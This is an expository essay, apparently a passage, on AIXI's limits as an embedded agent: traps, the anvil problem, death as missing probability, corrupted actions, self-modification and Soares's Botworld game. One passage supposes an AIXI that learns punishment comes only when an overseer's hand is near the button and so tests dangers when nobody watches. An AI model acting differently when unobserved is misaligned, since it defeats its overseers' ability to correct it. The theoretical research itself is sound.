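AIXI is still Pareto optimal, but so are a robot that never moves and an agent that tries to earn as little as possible. A stricter criterion, balanced Pareto optimality, lets gains in some environments make up for losses in others, with each environment weighted by its prior. AIXI satisfies this too, but only for its own prior. If we score AIXI with the weights from another universal machine, it can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score, and on some machines doing nothing scores almost as high as possible. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI has no nontrivial optimality property that is independent of the choice of machine.

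### Two doors

A robot stands in a corridor, where it receives a reward of 0.3 per step. It can stay or go through the left or the right door, and each door locks permanently behind it. The reward per step is 1 behind one door and 0 behind the other. The robot has $m$ steps in total, including the step through the door.

Suppose AIXI controls the robot. On its universal machine, the program for the hypothesis that the left door is good is two bits shorter than the program for the hypothesis that the right door is good, so its credences are 4/5 and 1/5. It expects $0.8m$ from the left door, $0.2m$ from the right and $0.3m$ from the corridor. It goes left, but the good door is on the right, so it earns nothing.

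A computable naturalised agent faces the same choice. Its designer gave it a prior that happens to be correct, perhaps because the prior reflects the fact that machines of the agent's kind break down in the left room. The agent gives 99% credence to the right door, goes through it and earns $m$.

AIXI considered the correct hypothesis from the start, with probability 1/5. Its first reward of 0 raises that probability to 1, so from the second step AIXI agrees with the naturalised agent about both doors. On the data AIXI receives, its total regret against that agent's forecasts is $\log_2(0.99/0.2)\approx2.3$ bits. AIXI's forecasts catch up, as the regret bound guarantees, but only after the door has locked.

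AIXI can also lose reward without making a bad forecast. Suppose it uses a different machine and so has credence 0.75 that both doors lead to traps, 0.20 that the left door is good and 0.05 that the right door is good. It now expects at most $0.2m$ from a door and $0.3m$ from the corridor, so it stays in the corridor. All three hypotheses predict the corridor's rewards equally well, so its credences never change.

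| Steps available | Regret after going left | Reward lost by going left | Regret in the corridor | Reward lost in the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 bits | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 bits | 1,000 | 0 | 700 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.3 bits | 1,000,000 | 0 | 700,000 |

AIXI earns less reward than the naturalised agent, and the gap grows in proportion to the time available, so no constant bounds it. If later rewards are discounted, the total on offer is finite, and AIXI loses all of it behind the left door.

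Even without traps, an agent's losses from poor actions can far exceed its losses from poor predictions. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* considers environments in which a single complex action is correct and all others fail. For example, a lock with a 20-bit code might give a reward of 1 whenever the agent enters the right code and 0 otherwise. An agent that doesn't know the code may need more than a million attempts to find it. It predicts well throughout, because it expects each attempt to fail and is nearly always right. If it initially considers all the codes equally likely, its total log loss by the time it finds the right one is exactly 20 bits. An agent that knew the code would have earned a reward on every one of those attempts.

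### No learner survives every trap

AIXI's defenders can reply that no agent without prior knowledge can reliably choose the right door. If we swap the two rooms, AIXI earns $m$ and the naturalised agent earns nothing. An agent that picks a door by tossing a coin loses $m/2$ on average in either arrangement. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* uses a similar pair of environments, in which the first action leads to heaven or hell, to argue that no single agent can do well in both. It suggests counting the wrong choice as one error instead of $m$ lost rewards, because an agent deserves little blame for a single mistake made with too little information.

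This is a good defence of AIXI's design, but it doesn't support Xia's claim that AIXI loses nothing in the long run to any program. The naturalised agent in the example is one such program, and AIXI loses everything to it. The agent didn't need to learn better than AIXI, because it started with the right information.

The reply also doesn't answer Orseau's result, because asymptotic optimality already makes allowance for traps and some other agents achieve it. One such agent uses Thompson sampling. It picks an environment at random according to its credences, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then picks again. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that the expected gap between this agent's value and the best value goes to zero in every environment in the class. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents an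 agent that achieves strong asymptotic optimality if it plans only a bounded distance ahead.

These agents' guarantee requires them to explore more. Suppose one of 1,000 untried levers gives a reward of 1 and the rest give nothing, while a familiar lever always gives 0.99. Over 1,000 steps, an agent that maximises expected reward keeps to the familiar lever and loses 10 points compared with knowing the answer. Thompson sampling searches for the better lever and loses about 500. If some of the levers could destroy the agent, the loss from searching might be much larger. A discussion of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a paper about this danger, describes a basic trade-off between learning and staying safe. On that view, an agent like AIXI handles the trade-off better than an asymptotically optimal one, but how well it does depends on its prior.

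Asymptotic optimality isn't an advantage that a naturalised program has over AIXI either. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic computable policy achieves even the weak version in all computable environments. They construct an environment that gives reward only for departures from the policy, much like the one used to prove that AIXI's policy is uncomputable. AIXI and the naturalised agent can therefore each beat the other in some environment.

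Good prediction does lead to good action under some conditions. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* reports that a Bayesian agent becomes optimal in the limit if the environment has finitely many states, no mistake cuts the agent off from any of them, and the agent looks further and further ahead. Exploration then takes up a vanishing share of the time the agent cares about. The result doesn't cover a machine that can break permanently, because a mistake could cut it off from the states in which it still works.

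### Is the bad prior a defect?

Cole Wyeth, who defends AIXI as a framework for research on agents, regards the bad-prior result as natural. A concept may be simple in one language and complicated in another, so choosing a universal machine builds in some knowledge about the world. He also thinks it is reasonable for an agent not to explore when exploring looks too risky. If its beliefs are wrong, people can correct them by giving it a suitable history of actions and percepts instead of relying on it to explore.

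*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows that a Bayesian agent can learn to act optimally from a history generated by a sufficiently exploratory policy, even if it would not have explored enough on its own. The robot with the dogmatic prior is an easy case because if its operator makes it leave the chair once and it receives any positive reward, that reward refutes $\nu$ and the fear disappears. But the operator has to know that the next room is safe. Similarly, in the two-door example, somebody must tell AIXI which door to avoid before it chooses.

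On Wyeth's reply, AIXI's success therefore depends on what its prior or its teachers supply. This seems reasonable as a view of learning in general, but it gives up the idea that AIXI's universal hypothesis class makes a naturalised agent's special knowledge redundant. The class may include that knowledge as a hypothesis, but AIXI may still give it too little credence when it has to act.

### What AIXI keeps

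AIXI does have one guarantee about reward. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) states it in the usual form: AIXI maximises expected cumulative reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. For every policy $\pi$, computable or not,

$$\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}}2^{-K(\nu)}\,V_\nu^{\mathrm{AIXI}}\;\ge\;\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}}2^{-K(\nu)}\,V_\nu^{\pi},$$

where the values are those at the start, before any percept arrives. This property is called Bayes-optimality, and it follows directly from AIXI's definition. If a naturalised agent earns more in one environment, AIXI must make up at least the weighted difference in others.

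In the first version of the two-door example, AIXI's choice has an expected reward of $0.8m$ under AIXI's prior, and the naturalised agent's choice has an expected reward of $0.2m$. Under the naturalised agent's prior, these values are $0.01m$ and $0.99m$ respectively. Each agent is Bayes-optimal relative to its own prior, and so is the robot that never leaves its chair.

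## Death, damage and tampering as environments

An agent's prior matters most when the agent cannot undo its mistakes, as when it destroys its own processor. Bensinger argues that AIXI is prone to this mistake because it has no adequate hypothesis about its own destruction. AIXI's hypotheses are rules that map actions to percepts, so they can cover an accident only through its effect on the percepts or on what the actions do. They can still cover many accidents, since death can end the percepts, a damaged motor can change what a command achieves, and someone who tampers with the chip's output can replace one command with another.

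### The anvil

Critics' main example is the anvil problem, in which engineers let a robot that runs AIXI design its own experiments, and it drops an anvil on its own head to see what happens. In Bensinger's dialogue, Rob says AIXI can't expect to die, but he finds it hard to say what it would expect to see next. It might expect the laboratory to look the same as before. If it has learned that grit on the lens blurs its view, it might expect a clearer picture once the camera is out of the way. Or it might expect to lift heavier objects without a clumsy body.

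This is too strong for AIXI as Hutter defines it, because $\mathcal{M}$ includes programs that print some percepts and then print nothing more. Rob's better argument is about weight. Compared with a short program that prints everything AIXI has seen so far and then continues, a program that prints the same percepts and then stops needs an extra instruction. AIXI's past can't have confirmed this instruction, because the percepts have always kept coming. If the instruction takes 20 bits, stopping is about a million times less credible than continuing. Rob compares this to a person who has repeatedly cut and burned himself this morning while trying to make toast, but who has little reason to think that the universe will end at his next attempt.

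Rob's argument assumes that stopping has to be added to a program that would otherwise continue normally. But suppose AIXI's leading program simulates the laboratory and prints whatever signal reaches the processor through the wire from the camera. When the simulated anvil flattens the camera, no signal arrives, so the program would need extra code to go on showing the laboratory. It still needs a rule for what to print when the wire no longer exists. It might print black images and zero rewards, print nothing, or switch to another camera in the building. AIXI can't use its data to choose between these rules, because the wire has always existed. Rob is right that nothing guarantees death a high weight, but his argument doesn't show that the weight must be negligible.

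AIXI can also avoid death while considering it unlikely. Suppose the robot earns 0.6 per step, out of a maximum of 1. It gives credence $d$ to the hypothesis that the anvil will end its rewards and credence $q$ to the hypothesis that, freed from its body, it will earn the maximum from then on. With its remaining credence, it expects the anvil to change nothing. Dropping the anvil has an expected gain of $0.4q$ and an expected loss of $0.6d$ per remaining step, so the robot drops it only if $q$ is more than 1.5 times $d$. If $d$ is one in a million and $q$ is one in ten million, it leaves the anvil alone. If the robot earned 0.99 per step, it would drop the anvil only if $q$ were more than 99 times $d$.

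The anvil argument therefore works only if programs that predict a happy afterlife sufficiently outweigh programs that predict death. Rob gives some reason to worry that they do when he notes that even people, who have the concept of death, often believe in an afterlife. But no theorem determines which programs are shorter, and the universal machine could be chosen to favour either.

### Death as missing probability

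The anonymous AIXI specialist saw no real distinction between percepts that stop and percepts that stay blank forever. An environment that sends "black" and a fixed reward at every step after the anvil falls is an ordinary computable hypothesis. The reward could be the worst possible or neutral.

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, by Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, proves a version of this equivalence. It defines the probability of death at step $t$, after history $h$ and action $a_t$, as the semimeasure's shortfall:

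$$L_\nu(ha_t)\;=\;1-\sum_{e_t}\nu(e_t\mid ha_t).$$

"Death" is a reasonable name for this because the agent must receive a new percept before it can choose a new action, so if the percept never arrives, it never acts again.

For any environment $\mu$, the paper constructs a second environment $\mu'$ whose probabilities sum to 1. It adds a death percept with reward 0, which arrives with the probability missing from $\mu$ and then repeats forever. Every policy has the same value in $\mu$ and $\mu'$, because the death percept adds nothing to the expected reward. In Bensinger's dialogue, Xia proposes adding a similar death symbol to AIXI's alphabet and deleting every hypothesis in which something else follows it. The theorem shows that AIXI doesn't need these changes to act as if it could die.

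The equivalence holds for values, not prior weights. A program can't always determine whether another program has stopped permanently or is still computing its next percept. So if $\mu$ is lower semicomputable but not computable, no program can produce the death percept with the right probability, and $\mu'$ is not in $\mathcal{M}$ even though $\mu$ is.

Since death implicitly has a reward of 0, whether an agent avoids or seeks it depends on the range of the other rewards. Martin, Everitt and Hutter prove this for AI$\mu$, the agent that knows its true environment. AI$\mu$ avoids certain death if rewards are never negative and some available action has a value above zero, and it seeks death if all rewards are negative. For example, if we subtract 1 from every reward of the robot that earns 0.6 per step, staying alive is worth −0.4 per step and death is still worth 0, so the robot prefers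 to die. If the environment had no shortfall, the subtraction would lower the value of every policy equally and leave the robot's preferences unchanged. They tentatively suggest using this effect as a safety device that would make an agent destroy itself once it became capable enough, but acknowledge that a suicidal agent would pose other risks.

Missing probability need not mean death, however. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, know of no strong argument that the two tend to coincide. A program that prints nothing more may just have run out of predictions, in which case the missing probability represents ignorance about what comes next. It could then belong to any possible continuation, so a semimeasure corresponds to a set of ordinary probability distributions. One cautious rule is to judge each policy by the distribution in the set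 that gives it the lowest expected reward.

They describe a "perilous" environment in which the two readings can be compared. Action 1 is safe and pays 1. Action 2 pays 2, but each time there is a probability of 1/2 that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. A reward counts for half its amount at the first step, a quarter at the second, and so on. The values are as follows:

| Meaning of the shortfall | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
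|---|---|---|
| Death, with no further reward | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, with the lowest possible rewards from then on | 1 | 4/3 |

The lowest reward in this environment is 1, so an agent that assumes the worst still expects 1 per step after the predictions run out. It therefore prefers action 2, while an agent that treats the shortfall as death prefers action 1. The two agents agree when the lowest reward is 0, because the worst continuation is then worth the same as death. So with rewards from 0 to 1, AIXI acts as if it might die under either reading.

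Wyeth and Hutter say that ignorance alone does not justify such pessimism. One alternative is to rescale the remaining forecasts to add up to one, which roughly means ignoring programs that have stopped predicting. AIXI could then represent death only as an endless series of blank percepts.

### What survival teaches

Suppose that in environment $\mu$ every step carries a 10% risk of death. Its safe counterpart, $\mu_{\text{norm}}$, gives the percepts the same relative probabilities but never stops. Each step that AIXI survives multiplies the odds in favour of $\mu$ by 0.9. If the odds start at 8 to 1, they are about even after 20 steps and about 24 to 1 against $\mu$ after 50. If these are the only two hypotheses, AIXI then estimates the risk of dying at the next step as about 0.4%, although in $\mu$ it is still 10%.

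Martin, Everitt and Hutter prove that if the true environment $\mu$ is computable, AIXI's estimate of its risk of death goes to zero along the history it experiences, whatever the true risk is. Only the agent's death would favour $\mu$ over its safe counterpart, and the agent can't update on that. This follows from Bayesian updating and doesn't depend on AIXI being Cartesian, so a naturalised Bayesian agent with the same hypotheses and data would make the same mistake.

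AIXI's estimate of its risk of death need not fall for actions it never takes. AIXI may never step off a cliff if doing so means certain death, and then its record will never show whether the cliff is dangerous. As the paper puts it, "AIXI learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal." Likewise, if AIXI starts out wary enough to leave an anvil alone, surviving other actions gives it no direct evidence that anvils are safe.

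AIXI might also learn about anvils from other machines. In the thread under Bensinger's post, the commenter cromulented doubted this, because AIXI would keep receiving percepts after its twin was destroyed, and would see the destruction as just another observation. Matheist, who had suggested letting the machines read each other's records, proposed dropping an anvil on one machine while the others are connected to it. The others would find garbage in place of its observations and rewards. If the best programs treat all the machines alike, each survivor should expect an anvil to turn its own observations and rewards into garbage.

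Itaibn0 described a case without a twin, in which AIXI runs on several computers that are in different places and share their data. Whenever one breaks, AIXI can no longer see or act in that place, and it could predict from this what would happen if they all broke. Another commenter, lmm, asked why AIXI would care about losing its view of a city, but suggested that it might notice that its goals are easier to achieve in cities where its computer is still running. Itaibn0 replied that lmm's suggestion answers the question. A fall in reward is what would matter to AIXI, and it can predict that without identifying itself with any of the computers.

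### Pain signals and guided training

Engineers don't have to wait for AIXI to discover such facts. According to Xia, Hutter suggests that a person should watch AIXI and press a reward button whenever it does the right thing. The person could also lower the reward a little when AIXI starts to lift an anvil, and raise the reward when AIXI moves away from the edge of a volcano. Sensors in the robot's body could automatically lower the reward when something presses too hard on the casing. AIXI could respond to this pain signal long before it had a theory of what the signal meant.

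People need similar help. Cyan remarked in the thread that his children would have maimed or killed themselves long ago without their parents' precautions. Bensinger agreed that an agent needs plenty of representative data as well as a naturalised design. He added that his criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI eventually formed a concept of death, and that the key question is whether it ever becomes a consistently rational agent.

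In the dialogue, Rob objects to training by punishment. A robot that rescues climbers has to work near cliffs, so punishing it for approaching them would interfere with its job, and one wrong step could still destroy it. Punishment also teaches AIXI what its programmers think is deadly, and AIXI may correctly predict that they will overlook an unfamiliar threat. If it notices that punishments come only when someone's hand is near the button, it may test the cliff edge when nobody is there and find that nothing happens.

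Small punishments at the edge don't rule out a large reward at the bottom either. Rob and Xia conclude that the expected punishment might have to be about as large as all the reward AIXI could still earn to make it avoid the fall as strongly as we want. Xia's best reply is that Solomonoff induction generalises extremely well. Given eight examples of deadly things that hurt more as they come closer, it should predict the same of a ninth.

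Automatic pain signals don't require a supervisor to be present, since the sensors go wherever the robot goes. They don't help with threats that no sensor detects in time. AIXI also can't learn from pain what would follow an injury worse than any it has survived, so its credence in a reward at the bottom of the cliff still depends on its prior.

### When an action comes out wrong

Tampering with the robot's commands is easier to represent than death, because the percepts continue. The anonymous specialist gave an example in which, from step 718 on, action $a_1$ has the effect that $a_2$ used to have. AIXI sends the command for its left arm and sees the right arm stretch out. This is another environment, whose program has to store the number 718 and the change. If AIXI is in this environment, it has been in it since the first step, so the true hypothesis stays the same when the action's effect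 changes.

Cole Wyeth has written down the general case. Let $a_i$ be the action that AIXI chooses and $a'_i$ the action that reaches the environment $\mu$. A corruption function $f$ gives the probability of each $a'_i$, given AIXI's choice, the earlier altered actions and the earlier percepts. The corrupted environment is then

$$\mu_f(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})\;=\;\sum_{a'_{1:t}}\mu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a'_{1:t})\prod_{i=1}^{t}f(a'_i\mid a'_{<i}a_i,e_{<i}).$$

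The sum covers every sequence of altered actions that could have produced the percepts. Suppose the left lever gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the right lever with probability 0.1, and a magnet makes the arm pull the other lever one time in five. Choosing left then gives a reward with probability $0.8\cdot0.9+0.2\cdot0.1=0.74$, and choosing right gives one with probability 0.26. AIXI can learn these probabilities the same way it learns about the levers.

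If $\mu$ is in $\mathcal{M}$ and $f$ is computable, then $\mu_f$ is also in $\mathcal{M}$. The altered action at each step depends only on the past and the current choice, so $\mu_f$ is chronological. The probabilities in $f$ add up to one, so the semimeasure condition still holds. For a given sequence of percepts and actions, $\mu_f$ is a finite sum of products of non-negative numbers that a program can approximate from below, so a program can approximate $\mu_f$ from below as well. The complexity of $\mu_f$ exceeds $K(\mu)+K(f)$ by at most a constant. The anvil can be modeled as an $f$ that turns every later choice into no movement.

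If $f$ is uncomputable, $\mu_f$ may not be in $\mathcal{M}$. For example, a fault might reverse the robot's action whenever the chip's forecast for the next reward is above 1/2. No program can reproduce the chip's forecasts after every history, so AIXI may have only approximate hypotheses about when the fault will reverse the action.

The specialist was right that an uncomputable change would defeat a computable agent too, if the change comes from an uncomputable process elsewhere in the world. But if a fault depends on a computable agent's forecasts, some program describes the fault exactly.

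### An AIXI that recomputes its actions

So far the history has recorded the actions AIXI chose. Suppose instead that an electrode changes the action inside the chip before the machine records it. The history then contains an action AIXI wouldn't have taken, and defining AIXI as the best policy doesn't specify what to do after such a history.

The simplest extension is to accept the recorded actions and maximise expected reward from there. Wyeth compares this to watching a friend play a video game badly and then taking over the controller. The friend's bad moves are not evidence about the rules of the game. This version of AIXI sees a bad action followed by the usual bad result, so it learns nothing about the electrode.

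According to Wyeth, Hutter always insisted that AIXI would not drop an anvil on its head, because people used to believe in immaterial souls and mostly did fine. Wyeth and Hutter disagreed for some time before discovering that their definitions differed slightly on what AIXI does after an action it wouldn't have chosen.

Wyeth's alternative ignores the recorded actions. It uses the percepts to work out what AIXI would have done:

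$$a^*(e)_t\;=\;\pi_{\mathrm{AIXI}}\bigl(a^*(e)_{<t}\,e_{<t}\bigr).$$

The policy $\pi_{\text{off}}$ first calculates AIXI's opening action, then adds the first percept and calculates the second action, and so on up to the present. It then acts as AIXI would after this reconstructed history. AIXI must break ties in a fixed way so that each history leads to one action. The policy is named for "off-policy" histories, which AIXI's own policy would not have produced. The recalculation takes about $t$ times as long, but a version that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best expected value is still limit-computable.

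Suppose the left lever always pays 1 and the right lever always pays 0. AIXI has learned this, and an engineer switches on the electrode for one step:

| Step | Electrode | Recorded action | Reward | Recomputed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | off | left | 1 | left |
| 11 | on | right | 0 | left |
| 12 | off | left | 1 | left |

At step 11, the simple extension learns that the right lever gave no reward, information it already had. The off-policy version learns that choosing left gave no reward at the only step when the electrode was on.

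The idea resembles the "reality check" in *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021). An agent with a reality check freezes if the history contains an action it would not have taken, on the grounds that such a history can't be real. Wyeth's agent instead corrects the history and continues.

His theorem states exactly what the correction achieves. Write $f\circ\pi_{\text{off}}$ for the policy that results when $f$ alters the choices of $\pi_{\text{off}}$. For every sequence of percepts,

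$$\sum_{a'_{1:t}}\mu^{f\circ\pi_{\text{off}}}(a'_{1:t},e_{1:t})\;=\;\mu_f\bigl(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a^*(e)_{1:t}\bigr).$$

The left side is the probability that the corrupted agent receives these percepts in $\mu$, and the right side is the probability that an uncorrupted AIXI receives them in $\mu_f$. The proof uses only the definitions. At each step $\pi_{\text{off}}$ chooses $a^*(e)_i$, which depends only on the percepts, and $f$ then gives the probability of each altered action. Multiplying these probabilities by $\mu$'s probability for the percepts and summing over all altered action sequences gives the definition of $\mu_f$ with $a^*(e)$ as the chosen actions.

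The two agents therefore earn the same expected reward. Wyeth takes this to mean that the off-policy version deals optimally with computable corruption. Strictly, it performs exactly as well as AIXI does in $\mu_f$, and AIXI can perform badly in an environment that belongs to its class.

The off-policy version can solve the wine example, in which a machine kept drinking because it planned to answer the quiz correctly afterwards. It now recomputes its answer the next day and finds that choosing the right answer after wine sometimes earns nothing. Once it puts the chance that the right answer earns points below 0.9, it expects less from an evening with wine than the 10 points it expects from staying sober, so it stops drinking. It has learned only that its choices sometimes don't work after wine, not that wine affects them, but this is enough to change its behaviour.

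A version of the theorem also covers a robot that can see in a mirror which action its body performed. Because its percepts show the altered action, it loses no information by ignoring the recorded one.

Wyeth uses these results to argue that engineers could teach AIXI to avoid the anvil. Before giving it powerful limbs, they let it learn about the outside world and interfere with its chip in ways that do no lasting harm. For instance, a magnet near one of its fuses might slow down its right arm. The same physics would explain the outside world and the interference, so an environment that combines them needs few extra bits and should gain weight. This environment should also predict that an anvil would corrupt AIXI's actions permanently, perhaps with a reward of 0 forever. Only parts of this argument have a proof:

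| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| $\mu_f$ is in $\mathcal{M}$ if $\mu$ is in $\mathcal{M}$ and $f$ is computable | Proved |
| The corrupted off-policy agent in $\mu$ receives the same percepts, with the same probabilities, as AIXI in $\mu_f$ | Proved |
| Harmless tests give high weight to environments in which $f$ follows the physics of the chip | Informal |
| These environments predict that an anvil would do permanent damage | Informal |
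| AIXI leaves the anvil alone | Informal, and depends on the credence it gives to a better life after the anvil |

Wyeth thinks AIXI is unlikely to conclude from the tests that its choices never matter, even though the chip's physics always determines the robot's actions. Without tampering, the actions are very hard to predict from the chip's physics, whereas $a^*$ matches them perfectly, so the hypothesis that AIXI's choices take effect should predict better. This argument is also informal, and it assumes a nearly perfect AIXI, since a cruder approximation might mistake its own earlier errors for corruption.

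The weakest step is the inference from harmless tests to the anvil. A program in which magnets disturb AIXI's actions but anvils set it free fits every harmless test as well as a program in which anvils are fatal, so AIXI's choice between them depends on which has more prior weight. The engineers also need tests that cause visible, limited damage, because if AIXI survives a test that carries a real risk of death unharmed, it becomes more confident that it is safe.

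### Damage to the reasoning itself

In Wyeth's construction, AIXI makes the correct choice and $f$ then alters it. But an anvil, a drug or a power surge can also damage the memory and calculations that lead to the choice. Bensinger argues in his dialogue that even a sensor pointed at AIXI's memory cells would not solve this problem. AIXI could predict the sensor's readings correctly and still assume that its future actions will follow from its present memories, because that assumption is built into its formula. In their paper on embeddedness, Wyeth and Hutter likewise describe AIXI as believing that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy.

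Suppose AIXI controls a robot that has read the three-digit code to a vault worth 10 points. The robot can take a shortcut that earns 1 point but passes through a field that erases its recent memories, or a longer route that earns nothing extra. AIXI plans as if it will still know the code, so it values the shortcut at 11 points and the longer route at 10. But after taking the shortcut it has to guess the code, so the shortcut is worth only $1+10/1{,}000=1.01$ points.

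Recomputing past actions doesn't help here, because the calculation needs the percepts that the field has erased. The robot reconstructs a consistent history in which it never saw the code or entered the field. As Rob says, punishing AIXI for tampering with its memory teaches it little if the tampering makes it forget the lesson. Xia proposes punishing it before it reaches the field, but this works only for fields the engineers know about.

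AIXI can represent some of the consequences with a suitable $f$. For example, $f$ can have the robot enter a random code whatever AIXI chooses after passing through the field. This hypothesis is computable and gives the shortcut its correct value of 1.01. But suppose somebody left a note with the code beside the vault. A forgetful AIXI would read the note and enter the right code, while this $f$ still predicts a random one. To predict the robot's behaviour in every case, $f$ would have to calculate what AIXI would do with the shortened history. No program can do that, so the resulting environment may not be in $\mathcal{M}$.

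Damage to AIXI's beliefs raises the same difficulty. If a power surge changes the weights the chip gives to its programs, the chip may then act like an AIXI with a different prior, and that agent is also uncomputable. If the surge damages the planning calculation, it also damages the method for recomputing past actions, so $a^*$ may be wrong.

*Embedded Agency* illustrates the underlying assumption with Alexei, a video game player who can hold every possible game in his head. He thinks about how to play, but never has to think about improving or protecting his own brain. The obvious fix is to connect the agent's output to its own program, so that its actions can change its reasoning. *failures of an embodied aixi* considers this for AIXI*tl* and objects that the result is no longer AIXI*tl*. A reply on the same page points out that the agent would still be AIXI*tl* at the first step, when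 it would choose an action on the false assumption that its output can't change its source code.

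## Choosing to rewrite oneself

Anvils and power surges change a machine's program by accident, but a machine can also change it on purpose. A robot that can reach its own keyboard could install new software. For Xia's claim to hold, AIXI must be as good as a naturalised reasoner at deciding whether to do so. AIXI is quite good at judging the programs it might install, but it has no way to judge the program it is already running.

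### Handing over control

The best case for AIXI comes from V_V, a commenter replying to Bensinger's point that no hypothesis represents AIXI as "me". V_V pointed out that some of AIXI's world-programs let AIXI perform one action, then ignore everything it does afterwards and pass control to a subroutine called AGENT. AIXI can predict that if that one action damages AGENT, its later rewards will be lower.

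We can state this precisely with a corruption function $f$, which describes how AIXI's chosen actions $a_i$ turn into the actions $a'_i$ that reach the environment $\mu$. Let $\sigma$ be a computable policy, and suppose that one of the available actions installs it. Before the installation, $f$ leaves every action alone. Afterwards,

$$f(a'_i\mid a'_{<i}a_i,e_{<i})\;=\;\sigma(a'_i\mid a'_1e_1\dots a'_{i-1}e_{i-1}).$$

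AIXI's choice $a_i$ doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so it no longer matters. Since $\sigma$ is computable, so is $f$, and the resulting environment is in $\mathcal{M}$ whenever $\mu$ is. A single $f$ can cover all possible successors if AIXI types in the successor's code and $f$ runs it. The value of installing a program is then the reward AIXI expects that program to earn.

For example, suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for each crate it stacks and has 100 steps left. AIXI's commands reach the motors over a slow radio link, so it expects to stack 0.70 crates per step if it keeps control. It could instead spend one step, with no reward, installing a program that runs in the motor controller and doesn't need the link. Two programs are available, but either might fail to work on this robot, which would then earn no further reward.

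| Option | Crates per step if it works | Chance that it works | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep control | 0.70 | 1 | 70.0 |
| Install A | 0.95 | 0.70 | 65.8 |
| Install B | 0.80 | 0.95 | 75.2 |

AIXI prefers B to keeping control, and keeping control to A. If there is a spare robot, AIXI can do better still by spending one step testing A on it. With probability 0.70 the test succeeds and AIXI installs A, which earns $98\cdot0.95=93.1$. If the test fails, it installs B, which has an expected total of 74.5. The expected total with the test is 87.5, so AIXI runs the test first. It can make this sensible choice without any concept of itself.

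In Bensinger's dialogue, Rob seems to accept this much. He says that if AIXI were building computable AIs to work in its environment, it would soon learn not to build Cartesian ones.

The first difficulty V_V mentioned is that AGENT has to be computable, so AIXI has no exact hypothesis in which its successor is another AIXI, perhaps with a better prior. This matters little in practice, because any successor that someone could write is computable. The second difficulty is more serious. AIXI has to give the AGENT hypotheses enough weight before it installs anything, but before the first installation its own record fits equally well with a world in which installing does nothing. V_V suggested that people cope with such dangers through innate expectations and teaching, and that something similar might work for AIXI. In the crate example, AIXI could watch engineers reprogram other robots and see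 that each one then follows its new program.

### The program already running

AIXI's estimate of 70 crates for keeping control depends on an assumption it can't question. As in the wine example, its formula treats every later action as the best one available, so AIXI values staying as it is as though its calculation will run perfectly at every later step.

Suppose the machine meant to carry out the calculation has a bug. It often chooses a bad grip, so it stacks only 0.40 crates per step. A third program, C, would certainly stack 0.65 per step. A naturalised reasoner that had noticed its own record would compare 40 crates with $99\cdot0.65\approx64.4$ and install C. The machine instead compares 64.4 with the 70 that flawless choices would earn, and keeps its present program. It may still correctly predict what each grip will achieve, including the bad ones it goes on to choose.

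The same machine can assign two different values to one program. If an engineer gives it a listing of its own buggy code and offers to install that code as a successor, an AGENT hypothesis values the offer at $99\cdot0.40=39.6$ crates, even though the installation would change nothing except for the lost step. AIXI's framework can assess the code accurately as long as it treats the code as another agent's.

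The off-policy version of AIXI, which recomputes what it should have done, could treat the bad grips as tampering and learn from them, but only if the recomputation doesn't contain the same bug.

Xia proposes to train AIXI instead, by rewarding it for changes to its hardware that look like upgrades. Rob's objection to training by punishment applies here too, since AIXI would pursue only the upgrades its programmers had thought of. In the thread, christopherj suggested cancelling all the agent's utility if certain bits are overwritten without first passing a sanity check. Quill_McGee thought such an agent would probably leave the anvil alone but wouldn't improve itself either. If the check did let good rewrites through, its designers would have solved the problem for AIXI.

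### The Precommitment game

Nate Soares makes a different argument in *Failures of an Embodied AIXI*, using a game that a machine can win only by rewriting itself. The game takes place in Botworld, a simulated grid whose robots carry computers that other robots can inspect.

There are two cells and two robots. Rob (no relation to the speaker in Bensinger's dialogue) starts in the left cell with cargo worth \$1, and Omega starts in the right cell with cargo worth \$100. After five steps, the player scores the value of everything that robots in the left cell are holding. Omega is willing to trade its cargo for Rob's, but only if Rob has bound itself to the trade in advance. Omega can't simulate Rob's large computer, so it checks the first eight memory registers. They must hold a short program that waits for the next step, drops the cargo, and waits again. After that, Rob's computer may run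 anything. The winning sequence is this:

| Step | Rob | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves to the right cell | Waits for a visitor |
| 2 | Has the required program in its registers | Inspects the registers |
| 3 | Drops the \$1 cargo | Drops the \$100 cargo |
| 4 | Picks up the \$100 cargo | Can pick up the \$1 cargo |
| 5 | Returns to the left cell | |

Suppose that Rob's computer runs AIXI*tl*, the computable version of AIXI. AIXI*tl* writes commands to the output register and controls nothing else. It can drop its cargo at step 3, but the program register still holds its code when Omega looks, so Omega keeps the \$100. Soares lets the game repeat as often as we like while Rob's memory carries over, so lack of practice doesn't explain the failure, and a short fixed program that can't learn anything wins every time.

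AIXI*tl* loses even if it understands exactly what Omega wants, because none of its commands rearranges the registers. The game therefore shows a limit on what AIXI*tl* can do, not on what it can represent. One commenter made a similar objection, blaming the "router" that translates AIXI*tl*'s output into the robot's behaviour. They added that a person would also lose, since nobody can reprogram their own brain by force of will.

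Soares accepts that an AIXI*tl* outside Botworld could write the winning program for Rob. He disputes the claim that AIXI*tl* is superior to every other agent with the same limits on time and program length. That claim is false for machines inside a world that responds to their code, and the failure of human players doesn't make it true.

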